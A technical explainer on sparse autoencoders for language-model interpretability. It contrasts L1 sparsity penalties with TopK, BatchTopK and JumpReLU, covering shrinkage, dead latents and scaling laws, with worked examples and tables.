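# Setting the Sparsity of Sparse Autoencoders Directly: TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

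## Sparse autoencoders and the trouble with an L1 coefficient

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how neural networks compute their outputs, use SAEs to see which concepts a model represents at a given point in a text. When they train an SAE, they have to decide how many directions the sum may contain. In early SAEs for language models, they influenced this number through an L1 penalty on the size of the SAE's hidden values, but could not tell in advance how many directions a given penalty would produce. Three methods from 2024, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, give them more direct control over the number.

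A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its meaning hard to read off. One explanation is that models store concepts, or features, as directions in the space of activations, and fit in more features than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. This arrangement, called superposition, causes little interference between features as long as only a few are present at a time. If this explanation is right, each activation is roughly a sparse sum of feature directions, and a network that learns to write activations as sparse sums might recover those directions. It is hard to check whether it has, because nobody knows what the true features of a language model are (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026, *SynthSAEBench*).

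### What the network computes

The training data come from running the language model over a large body of text and recording, for each token (a word or part of a word), the vector of numbers at one chosen place in the model. Call this vector, the activation, x. The SAE has a single layer of hidden units, or latents. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write its encoder and decoder like this:

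π = W_enc x + b_enc

f = ReLU(π)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each latent i has an encoder direction, which is a row of W_enc, and a decoder direction d_i, which is a column of W_dec. The encoder takes the dot product of x with the encoder direction and adds a bias to get the latent's pre-activation π_i. ReLU then replaces negative pre-activations with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the latent's value f_i is either zero (the latent is off) or positive. The decoder multiplies each decoder direction by its latent's value, then adds the results and a bias vector to get the reconstruction x̂.

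The decoder directions together form the dictionary, which has many more entries than x has coordinates. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google whose main activation vectors have 3,584 coordinates.

The usual loss for an early SAE has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty, which is the sum of the M latents' values, is the only part of the loss that favours switching latents off. The sparsity coefficient λ sets how much accuracy training trades for a smaller sum.

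### Measuring sparsity and fidelity

L0 is the number of active latents on a token, and papers usually report its average over many tokens. If one latent has the value 3 on a token, another has 0.5 and the rest are zero, L0 is 2 and the L1 sum is 3.5. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes L0 as the most direct measure of sparsity. Researchers care mainly about L0 because anyone trying to understand an activation has to look at every active latent, whatever its value.

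Researchers penalize L1 instead of L0 because training follows the gradient of the loss, and L0 has no useful gradient. It stays the same as a latent's value falls from 3 to 2 to 0.1, then drops by one when the value reaches zero. Minimizing L0 exactly is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) describes the L1 norm as the classical convex substitute for L0.

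Normalized MSE measures accuracy as the mean squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. A perfect SAE scores 0, and one that does no better than predicting the mean scores 1. Some papers call this the fraction of variance unexplained, and others report the explained variance, which is one minus this value.

Delta LM loss measures how much a language model's next-token prediction loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation partway through the model. An older variant, loss recovered, compares this rise with the rise from setting the activation to zero. This makes the SAE look better than it is, because zeroing a model's main activation vector almost completely ruins its predictions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, inserted an SAE with 16 million latents into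 OpenAI's GPT-4. Loss recovered was 98.2%, but GPT-4 with the SAE inserted predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Some latents stop activating on any input, and researchers call these dead. Dead latents use memory and computation but contribute nothing to the reconstruction. In practice, Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead once it has gone 10 million tokens without activating. In their experiments, up to 90% of latents died when they took no steps to prevent it.

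Fewer active latents generally mean a worse reconstruction, so an SAE's error is hard to interpret without its L0. To compare two kinds of SAE, researchers train several of each at different sparsity levels and plot reconstruction quality against L0, which gives a reconstruction–sparsity curve for each kind. The better kind reconstructs more accurately at the same L0, though its latents may not be more meaningful. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows this tradeoff for a sparse dictionary of 8,192 latents on Pythia-160M, a small open model. Raising the sparsity weight from 0.4 to 1.8 lowered L0 from about 160 to about 23 and the explained variance from 0.75 to 0.53.

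### What each penalty does to one latent

The difference between penalizing L1 and penalizing L0 is easiest to see with a single latent. Suppose its decoder direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The latent then contributes a separate term to the squared error, (a − f)², where a is the value that would give the best reconstruction and f is the value the encoder outputs.

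Under the L1 penalty, the quantity to minimize is (a − f)² + λf. Its derivative with respect to f is −2(a − f) + λ, which is zero when

f = a − λ/2.

If a is smaller than λ/2, then a − λ/2 is negative and the best available value is f = 0. For example, if a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is lowest at f = 0.9, where the squared error is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.18, for a total of 0.19. At the correct value, f = 1, the error is zero but the penalty is 0.2. Minimizing the loss therefore underestimates every active latent by λ/2, a systematic error called shrinkage.

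Now suppose the loss adds a penalty of λ for each active latent, regardless of its value. Making f smaller doesn't reduce this penalty, so the best active value is f = a, which gives a loss of λ. Switching the latent off gives a loss of a². The loss is therefore lowest when the latent keeps its full value if a² exceeds λ and is off otherwise. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 with the latent on and 1 with it off, so the latent stays on at exactly 1.

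With λ = 0.2, the two penalties treat stronger and weaker latents as follows.

| Ideal value a | Best value under L1 | Best value under a charge per active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty subtracts the same amount from every active latent, so weak latents lose the largest share of their value. It also filters poorly, because at this λ it removes only latents below 0.1, while a fixed penalty per active latent removes everything below √0.2, or about 0.45. Raising the L1 coefficient to λ ≈ 0.89 would move its cutoff to 0.45, but it would also shrink a latent that should be 1 to 0.55.

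Real dictionaries have far more directions than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles, and the calculation is only a guide. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Fixing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked through essentially the same example, then looked for the effect in SAEs trained on each of the six layers of Pythia-70m. In every layer but the last, reconstructions were on average less than 90% as long as the original activations. They then gave each latent an adjustable scaling factor and retrained the decoder along with these factors, without a sparsity penalty. The average increase in a latent's value was almost uncorrelated with the latent's strength (−0.08), which fits a constant loss of λ/2. But the increase was larger for latents that were active more often, which the one-latent calculation does not predict.

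Short reconstructions do not by themselves prove shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) show in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that even an unbiased SAE, if it is imperfect, must produce reconstructions somewhat shorter than its inputs. They therefore measured the single rescaling factor that, applied to all of an SAE's reconstructions, would minimize the error. Even by this fairer measure, the L1 SAEs' reconstructions were too small, and the shortfall grew as λ rose. Gao and colleagues found the same bias when they re-optimized the values of active latents after training.

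### Why the coefficient is an awkward control

A researcher who wants about 50 active latents per token has to find the right λ by training SAEs, and a λ that works in one place may fail in another. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports L0 at three sites in small transformers, for SAEs with the same number of latents and training steps. Two of the sites are in an MLP, the feed-forward part of a layer, and the third is the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs.

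| λ | L0, one-layer model, MLP | L0, four-layer model, MLP | L0, four-layer model, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.6 | 264.0 | 81.6 |
| 5 | 38.7 | 69.9 | 33.2 |
| 10 | 20.1 | 26.5 | 8.7 |

At λ = 5, L0 differs by a factor of two across the three sites, and a correction for this at one value of λ does not work at another. Doubling λ from 5 to 10 roughly halves L0 in the one-layer model but cuts it to about a quarter in the residual stream of the four-layer model. L0 can vary even more between layers of a single model. Wright and Sharkey used one coefficient throughout Pythia-70m, and L0 ranged from 13 in the first layer to 81 in the last.

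The effect of λ depends partly on the scale of the data. If every activation doubles, squared errors quadruple while the L1 sum only doubles, so the same λ has half the relative effect. In the one-latent example, f becomes 2a − λ/2, so the shrinkage is half as large relative to the activation. Anthropic's team rescaled each dataset to a standard average length so that λ would have the same effect for models of different sizes. The SAEs in the table were trained after that rescaling, so it evidently removes only some of the variation.

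*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026), a small single-author study, trained L1 SAEs on the change that a fine-tuning add-on makes to a Gemma 2 model's activations, with a target of 20 to 50 active latents. Without input normalization, a coefficient of 0.0002 gave an L0 of 7,941, nearly half of the 16,384 latents. A coefficient of 0.1 still gave 2,957, and a coefficient of 10 gave 7.5. With normalized inputs, coefficients around 0.1 landed near the target, but L0 did not fall steadily as the coefficient rose: 0.08 gave 43 active latents, 0.12 gave 53 and 0.15 gave 31. These were short individual runs, so some of this irregularity is probably noise, but anyone tuning λ has to deal with noise of this size.

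Even a fixed λ does not determine L0. Anthropic's team describe cases in which training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 sum by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. This can happen because a latent with a value of 0.001 adds almost nothing to L1 but adds 1 to L0, so many barely active latents can appear or disappear with little effect on the loss.

In practice, researchers train several SAEs and choose among them, or interpolate between two runs. Gao and colleagues had to interpolate for every method except TopK to compare methods at an L0 of 128. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a controller that adjusts λ during training until L0 reaches a target.

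### Evading the penalty by rescaling

The L1 penalty has another weakness, regardless of the choice of λ. Dividing all the encoder's weights and biases by ten and multiplying every decoder direction by ten reduces each latent's value, and therefore the L1 sum, to a tenth. The same latents remain active, and the reconstruction does not change. Through repeated rescaling of this kind, training could bring the penalty arbitrarily close to zero without making the code any sparser.

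One repair is to hold every decoder direction at length 1, so that the decoder has no room to compensate. This was the practice in the early SAEs, and *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) still uses it. The other is to multiply each latent's value by the length of its decoder direction inside the penalty:

λ (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + f_M‖d_M‖)

Shrinking f_i and stretching d_i by the same factor now leaves the penalty unchanged. Anthropic's team adopted this version in April 2024 and considered it the most important change to their earlier recipe. Both fixes close the loophole, but shrinkage remains because the penalty still falls when a latent contributes less. A penalty on L0 needs neither fix, because rescaling does not change which latents are active.

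### Choosing latents and measuring them

An SAE's encoder has to detect which latents should be on and estimate how large their values should be. A ReLU encoder uses the same number for both, and this more general difficulty underlies shrinkage.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a toy example in the JumpReLU paper. When the feature that a latent tracks is present, the latent's pre-activation is high, say around 1. When the feature is absent, the pre-activation is low but can still be positive, say up to 0.3, because other features overlap with this one a little. ReLU passes every positive number, so the latent activates on many tokens where the feature is absent, and these false positives inflate L0. Lowering the encoder's bias by 0.3 removes them, but it also reduces the genuine activations from about 1 to 0.7. JumpReLU avoids the conflict with a separate threshold.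 It outputs zero for pre-activations below 0.3 and leaves those above it unchanged, which removes the false positives without shrinking the genuine activations.

A simpler fix is to train with L1 and correct the values afterwards, which helps somewhat. Wright and Sharkey reduced squared error by 6% with scaling factors alone, and by 9% when they also retrained the decoder. In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder selects which latents are on, another sets their values, and the L1 penalty applies only to the part that selects. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that, on the models they tried, Gated SAEs typically needed about half as many active latents as ordinary L1 SAEs for a comparable reconstruction. They then took a trained L1 SAE, froze all its directions, and trained only a correction to the values. This removed the shrinkage, but most of the gap to the Gated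 SAE remained. The L1 penalty had evidently led the SAE to learn worse directions, which correcting the values cannot fix.

Some evidence favors the L1 penalty. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures how often the same latents recur in SAEs trained from different random seeds. In models where a single direction accounts for at least 93% of the variance in activations, the 50 most important latents of TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recurred less often than the dictionary as a whole, by 7 to 53 percentage points. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 recurred in every model. The penalty on latent values seems to be responsible. On GPT-2, adding such a penalty to a Gated SAE raised the recurrence of its top 50 latents from 11% to 98%, with slightly lower reconstruction error and an L0 of 60 instead of 57. Neither of the two Gemma models showed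 the problem under any method, so this looks like a benefit for models whose activations vary mostly along one direction, not a general reason to return to L1.

TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU drop the penalty on activation values and select latents with an explicit cut-off. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and zeroes the rest. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, with a training penalty of λ per active latent. The coefficient λ must still be chosen, but it applies to the number of active latents rather than their values.

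## TopK: a fixed number of active latents per token

A TopK SAE replaces the encoder's ReLU with a rule that keeps only the k largest pre-activations of each token. Choosing k fixes L0, so the L1 penalty is unnecessary. With k = 32, each token gets 32 active latents, whatever the layer or the scale of its activations.

The method predates its use on language models by a decade. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained small autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and toys to learn hidden values that would help a classifier. Earlier methods of encouraging sparsity combined penalties, activation functions and sampling steps, and some didn't guarantee a sparse code for every input. Makhzani and Frey's network was linear except for one step, which kept only the k largest hidden values. They also tied the weights, making the encoder matrix the transpose of the decoder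 matrix, so each hidden unit had the same encoder and decoder direction. On the digits, units trained with k = 100 learned small local fragments, while those trained with k = 40 learned longer pen strokes, which were more useful to a simple classifier.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI applied TopK to GPT-2 small and GPT-4 in 2024. They let the encoder and decoder weights change independently during training and added measures to reduce dead latents, a serious problem in large dictionaries.

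### One training step

Gao and colleagues' SAE computes

f = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

and its loss is the squared error alone, ‖x − x̂‖². The encoder subtracts a learned bias vector, b_pre, from the activation, and the decoder adds it back at the end.

An SAE with five latents and k = 2 might multiply x − b_pre by W_enc and get the pre-activations 2.1, 1.3, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.2. TopK keeps 2.1 and 1.3 and sets the other three to zero. The reconstruction is x̂ = 2.1 d₁ + 1.3 d₂ + b_pre, and the error vector is e = x − x̂.

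Training now adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error. For a latent that TopK kept, the derivative of the loss with respect to its value f_i is −2 d_i · e. If the error e still points partly along d₁, this derivative is negative, and the update changes latent 1's encoder direction to raise its value. The update also moves d₁ a little towards e. For the three latents that TopK set to zero, the gradients for the encoder and decoder directions are both zero, so their weights stay the same. A small change in their pre-activations wouldn't affect the reconstruction, and neither would a change in their decoder directions, which are multiplied by zero. The ranking of latents gets no useful gradient, and it changes only when updates to b_pre and the kept latents alter the pre-activations on later tokens.

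This loss does not favor smaller values. In the earlier one-latent example, the loss for an active latent is now (a − f)², which is lowest at f = a, so there is no shrinkage. There is also no penalty that rescaling could reduce, but Gao and colleagues still hold every decoder direction at length 1 because this slightly lowers the error. It also makes each latent's value equal to the length of its contribution, so TopK keeps the k largest contributions.

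If all the directions were at right angles, and each latent's encoder and decoder directions matched, this selection would give the best possible reconstruction from k latents. When directions overlap, a latent can have a large pre-activation merely because similar latents should be active. Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which the overlap does no harm. Suppose that x is an exact sum of k dictionary directions of length 1, with values between z_min and z_max, and that no two directions have a dot product larger than c in size. Overlap can then shift a pre-activation by at most k c z_max, so the correct latents rank highest if

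k c ≤ z_min / (2 z_max).

For 32 latents of equal value, this condition requires c to be at most 1/64, or about 0.016. Even two random directions in 3,584 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 9B's activations, typically have a dot product of about 0.017. The theorem therefore does not cover SAEs of realistic size, where the selection is only approximately right.

Gao and colleagues' code also applies a ReLU after the selection, so that no latent can have a negative value. For any reasonable k, the k largest pre-activations are almost always positive already, and the training curves with and without the ReLU are indistinguishable. The ReLU changes the result only when a token has fewer than k positive pre-activations, in which case fewer than k latents are active. This happened in Bal's toy SAEs, which have 128 latents for eight-dimensional activations. Their average L0 was 4.00 at k = 4 but 12.92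 at k = 13.

Fixing k also reduces computation. Only k latents per token contribute to the decoder's output and to the gradients, so Gao and colleagues wrote routines that skip the inactive ones. These routines leave the encoder's forward pass as the only step that involves every latent, and in theory make training up to six times as efficient.

### Why latents die, and two remedies

A latent that ranks outside the top k on every token never receives a gradient that could raise its rank, so it stays dead unless changes elsewhere in the network happen to revive it. Makhzani and Frey encountered this problem in 2013. When k was small, the first passes through the data assigned individual units to groups of images, much as a clustering algorithm would, and later passes strengthened only those units. They therefore started with k = 100, so that every unit had a good chance of being selected,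 and lowered it steadily to 15 over the first half of training. Researchers still use such schedules. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) lowered k from 200 to 20 early in training when they fitted SAEs with 65,536 latents to a reasoning model.

Dead latents are more common in large dictionaries. The death rate of up to 90% mentioned earlier comes from an SAE with about two million latents on GPT-2 small, at k = 32. Gao and colleagues found two techniques that together prevented most latents from dying.

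Gao and colleagues initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each latent's encoder direction starts parallel to its decoder direction. A latent then has a high pre-activation when the input x contains its decoder direction, which is when adding that direction reduces the error. If the two directions were random and independent, a newly selected latent would add a direction unrelated to the one that caused its selection. Makhzani and Frey's tied weights keep the directions matched throughout training, whereas Gao and colleagues match them only at the start. This initialization substantially lowered the error in their tests.

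The other measure is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which asks dead latents to reconstruct what the living ones miss. For each token, Gao and colleagues compute the main reconstruction and its error e as usual. They then take the dead latents with the largest pre-activations, commonly 512 of them, and decode these into a vector ê that should match e. The full loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) ‖e − ê‖².

The dead latents now receive a gradient towards directions that the main reconstruction lacks, and some eventually rank in the top k on ordinary tokens. AuxK adds only about 10% to training compute because it reuses the encoder's pre-activations. The results are not very sensitive to the exact values 512 and 1/32. With both measures, 7% of the latents were dead in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 SAE.

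*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained TopK SAEs with and without AuxK, which gives a sense of how much AuxK contributes by itself. The SAEs had 9,216 latents and were trained on text embeddings from Google's Gemini, which are vectors that represent whole passages for search. Without AuxK, an average of 2,713 latents were dead at k = 64, 1,296 at k = 128 and 374 at k = 256, so a larger k also helps. With AuxK, the average fell to 38 at k = 64 and 184 at k = 128. Each average covers only three training runs, and the runs with AuxK varied a lot.

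AuxK does not prevent dead latents in every model. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on many kinds of model. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They traced the difference to the average activation, μ. At the start of training, a latent with encoder direction w has a pre-activation of w · μ + w · (x − μ) on a token with activation x, and only the last term varies between tokens. If μ is large, latents that point away from it have negative pre-activations on every token, while the few most aligned with it fill all k places.

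Simon and colleagues measure this effect by the ratio r of the length of μ to the length of the vector of the coordinates' standard deviations. For random starting weights and a test on 100,000 tokens, they derive two approximate rates, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and t is the point below which a share 1 − k/n of that distribution lies:

share of latents whose pre-activation is never positive ≈ Φ(−4.26/r)

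share of latents never in the top k ≈ Φ(t − 4.26/r)

With 8,192 latents, k = 64 and r = 5, the formulas give about 20% and 94%. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, r predicted the ranking of actual death rates well (rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.89).

Many of these latents revive during training. In experiments on synthetic data with r = 20, latents with positive pre-activations that had ranked too low entered the top k within about 200,000 steps, as the values of the living latents fell. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations revived only as b_pre approached μ, which took much longer. When r was 30 or more, 75% to 90% of all latents were still dead after two million steps. The ReLU makes little difference in the main reconstruction, but AuxK also applies one before decoding, which blocks the gradient for negative pre-activations. AuxK therefore cannot revive latents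 whose pre-activations are permanently negative. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which applies SAEs to vision-language models, replaces the ReLU in AuxK with a leaky version that lets some gradient through for negative values.

Simon and colleagues recommend starting b_pre at the center of the activations, which removes the constant term. On one layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with AuxK, but almost none with this starting point. Gao and colleagues had already started b_pre at the geometric median, a robust kind of average, but didn't test how much it helped. It may not have mattered much for language models, since Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. The severe cases were mostly protein and vision models.

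### Testing for shrinkage

Because TopK training has no L1 penalty, it should not shrink the values of active latents. Gao and colleagues tested this by recording which latents a trained SAE activated on each input. They then kept those selections and the decoder fixed and searched for the non-negative latent values that minimized the squared error. If training had made the values systematically too small, this refinement should raise them. The values did rise in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but in TopK SAEs the adjustments were smaller and had no upward tendency.

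Bal repeated the test on a toy model that squeezes 32 known features into eight dimensions, using SAEs with about four active latents.

| SAE | Average change in active values | Reduction in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The TopK SAE's error fell by almost two thirds even though its values did not rise on average. Its encoder evidently overestimates some values and underestimates others, and these errors cancel out on average. TopK removes the bias caused by an L1 penalty, but not the error from computing every value in a single pass.

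The two experiments differ on how much of TopK's advantage comes from avoiding shrinkage. Gao and colleagues found that refinement closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK SAEs, so TopK must also have learned better directions or selected latents better. In Bal's toy model, the average errors before refinement were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. A 91% reduction would bring the L1 error far below TopK's unrefined error, which suggests that shrinkage explains the whole gap in the toy model. Gao and colleagues' result is the better guide to practice because it comes from real language models, and it agrees with the earlier finding that correcting an L1 SAE's values does not repair its directions.

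### A scaling law for dictionary size and k

With an L1 penalty, each training run ends at its own L0, so the effect of a larger dictionary is hard to separate from the effect of a different sparsity. With TopK, researchers can train SAEs on a grid of dictionary sizes n and sparsity levels k. Gao and colleagues did this on GPT-4, training each SAE until its error stopped improving, and fitted one formula to the normalized MSE:

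L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k ln k + β_n ln n + γ ln k ln n) + exp(ζ + η ln k)

with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085.

The first exponential is the part of the error that a larger dictionary can reduce. The second depends only on k and would remain however large the dictionary became. For n = 131,072 and k = 32, ln n is about 11.78 and ln k is about 3.47. The first exponent is then −0.50 + 0.90 − 0.20 − 1.72, or about −1.51, which gives an error of 0.22. The second is −1.32 − 0.29, or about −1.61, which gives 0.20. The total error is 0.42. The same calculation for a larger k and a larger dictionary gives the following values.

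| n | k | Reducible error | Remaining error | Normalized MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 32 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 1,048,576 | 128 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Quadrupling k lowers the error from 0.42 to 0.34, while an eightfold larger dictionary lowers it only to 0.36. The two changes also reinforce each other, because γ is negative. For a fixed k, the reducible error is proportional to n^(−(0.017 + 0.042 ln k)). The exponent is about −0.16 at k = 32 and −0.22 at k = 128, so an eightfold increase in n removes 29% of the reducible error at k = 32 and 37% at k = 128.

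The formula applies only while k is small, since reconstruction becomes trivial as k approaches the number of coordinates in x. Its constants also come from a single layer, five sixths of the way through GPT-4. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a version without the remaining-error term to each of the 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, using 844 publicly released JumpReLU SAEs. At k = 50, the exponent of n was smallest in the middle layers and peaked about five sixths of the way through, where it came within about 0.03 of Gao and colleagues' value of 0.181. Larger dictionaries therefore help some layers much less than others. Layers whose activations lie on more strongly curved surfaces tended to have smaller exponents, perhaps because a few straight directions approximate a curved surface poorly. The individual exponents are rough, because most layers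 had SAEs of only two sizes and the larger SAEs had different training budgets. The variation between layers is still clear enough that the GPT-4 constants need checking before they are applied to another model.

A lower error does not necessarily mean that an SAE has found more features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with a latent for every possible activation could reconstruct everything perfectly with k = 1, but would explain nothing. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe a less extreme version in theory. If some features vary along several dimensions, an SAE can use many latents to cover one such feature in increasing detail, and learn far fewer features than it has latents. It is not yet clear whether SAEs on real language models do this.

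### Penalties before the selection

TopK's loss does not constrain the pre-activations that fall outside the top k. In the example with five latents, the discarded 0.9 and 0.4 could take any value below 1.3 without changing the loss. A latent can therefore respond moderately to many inputs that have little to do with its main concept, and on some of them it will rank high enough to be selected.

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, try to make latents more selective by penalizing the values before TopK selects from them. They test two penalties. The off-support penalty is the sum of the positive pre-activations that TopK discards, so it pushes the 0.9 and the 0.4 towards zero but does not act on the 2.1 and the 1.3. The ratio penalty is the sum of all the positive pre-activations divided by the Euclidean length of the vector they form. This ratio is √m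 for m equal values and 1 for a single non-zero value, so the penalty favors concentrating the code in a few large values. Doubling every value leaves the ratio unchanged, so this penalty does not shrink all the values as L1 does.

Both penalties apply only to latents that TopK selects at least once in the current batch. A latent that is never selected has no reconstruction gradient to oppose the penalty, so the penalty would push it towards permanent inactivity. When Jacquier and colleagues removed this restriction, the number of dead latents in one setting rose from 40 to 2,514 out of 8,192.

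They trained SAEs on image embeddings from three vision models (CLIP, SigLIP2 and a supervised vision transformer) and two image collections, with k at 32, 64 and 128. They scored each latent by the similarity among the images that activate it. These are the average scores for ImageNet at k = 32, along with the explained variance, R².

| Vision model | Score: TopK alone | Score: off-support penalty | Score: ratio penalty | R² in the same order |
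|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.498 | 0.526 | 0.503 | 0.775, 0.774, 0.777 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.586 | 0.774, 0.774, 0.775 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.414 | 0.776, 0.780, 0.800 |

The off-support penalty raised the score in all 18 combinations of model, image collection and k, with essentially no loss of reconstruction quality. The gain ranged from slight for SigLIP2 to large for the supervised transformer. The score measures similarity using the same vision model that the SAE was trained on, so it could overstate the improvement, but a check against human labels also showed a gain. For the supervised transformer at k = 32, the average share of a latent's activating images that belonged to its most common class rose from 24% to 38%. The ratio penalty gave smaller gains in these scores and tended to produce more dead latents, but it made reconstruction depend less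 on keeping k at its training value. This dependence is a known weakness of TopK, which Gao and colleagues had addressed by training at several values of k at once (Multi-TopK).

These penalties bring back a coefficient to tune, and Jacquier and colleagues searched for a suitable value in every setting. A poor choice matters less than with an L1 SAE, because k still fixes the number of active latents and the scores improved over a broad range of coefficients. The experiments cover only image embeddings, so it is unclear whether language-model SAEs would benefit as much.

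### The same k for every token

The main objection to TopK is that it gives simple and complex tokens the same number of latents. A comma in a list may need only a few, while a technical term in the middle of an argument may need many. With a single k, the SAE fills the comma's remaining places with latents of little relevance and leaves out some that the technical term needs. Gao and colleagues themselves say the fixed count is probably suboptimal.

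*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) shows the problem on synthetic data with five concepts of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE got a concept's normalized MSE below 20% only when k was larger than the concept's dimension. With k = 32, it could represent the three smallest concepts well but not the two largest.

*AdaptiveK* (2025) instead predicts a suitable k for each input from an estimate of the input's complexity. In one configuration, k ranged from 58 to 315 on test inputs, but this wide range improved reconstruction only slightly. That configuration explained 74.2% of the variance with an average of 232 latents, while one that kept k between 143 and 225 explained 73.8% with an average of 188.

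*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains a small additional network to choose k for each input. During most of training, a smooth approximation of TopK lets gradients reach this network, and a penalty discourages an average k above the target. The network assigned few latents to pictures of a single object on a plain background, and many to crowded scenes or images containing text. But on activations from Gemma 2 2B, with a target of 40, SoftSAE explained 84.6% of the variance with an average of 36.7 latents, while TopK explained 85.7% with 40. Using slightly fewer latents accounts for only part of that gap. SoftSAE also took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for TopK.

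On real activations, a variable k has so far helped much less than the artificial example suggests. A fixed k may do only modest harm in practice, or these predictors may not yet assign latents well. Gao and colleagues suggest a simpler relaxation that needs no predictor: constrain the average L0 and let the number of active latents vary from token to token.

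## BatchTopK: a fixed average across a batch

BatchTopK is the simpler relaxation that Gao and colleagues had in mind. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced it as a small change to TopK. On GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, it reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK at the same k.

Training processes tokens in batches. For a batch of n tokens and a dictionary of M latents, the encoder produces n × M pre-activations, one for each pair of a token and a latent. TopK ranks the pre-activations of each token separately. BatchTopK ranks all n × M of them together, keeps the n × k largest and sets the rest to zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes the rule as a choice of pairs:

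S = the n × k pairs (token t, latent i) with the largest total pre-activation

f_i(t) = π_i(t) if (t, i) is in S, and 0 otherwise

The decoder and the loss are the same as for TopK, including the AuxK term for dead latents.

The number of active latents in the whole batch is thus fixed at n × k, which makes the batch average exactly k. A single token can have any number of active latents, including none, and a single latent can be active on any number of tokens. (Some versions, such as the one in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), apply a ReLU before the ranking. The average could then fall below k, but only if the batch had fewer than n × k positive pre-activations.)

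The average does not have to be a whole number. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 1.8 on synthetic data. Their batches had 500 samples, so the SAE kept 900 values per batch. A TopK SAE would have to use either one or two latents for every sample.

### A batch of three tokens

Suppose k = 2, a batch contains three tokens, and the SAE has four latents whose decoder directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Suppose also that the encoder finds the ideal value of every latent. The squared error on a token is then the sum of the squares of the values the selection discards.

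| Token | Latent values | TopK keeps | Error | BatchTopK keeps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 5, 4 | 13 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0 |
| B | 1.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 1.5, 0.4 | 0.10 | none | 2.51 |
| C | 6, 2.5, 0.9, 0.2 | 6, 2.5 | 0.85 | 6, 2.5 | 0.85 |
| Total | | six values | 13.95 | six values | 3.36 |

Both methods keep six values, but BatchTopK's total error is about a quarter of TopK's. TopK drops a 3 from token A, which adds 9 to the squared error, and keeps a 0.4 on token B, which would add only 0.16 if dropped. BatchTopK keeps two more values on A and none on B. When the latents' directions are at right angles, keeping the largest values in the batch always gives the lowest total error for a given number of active latents.

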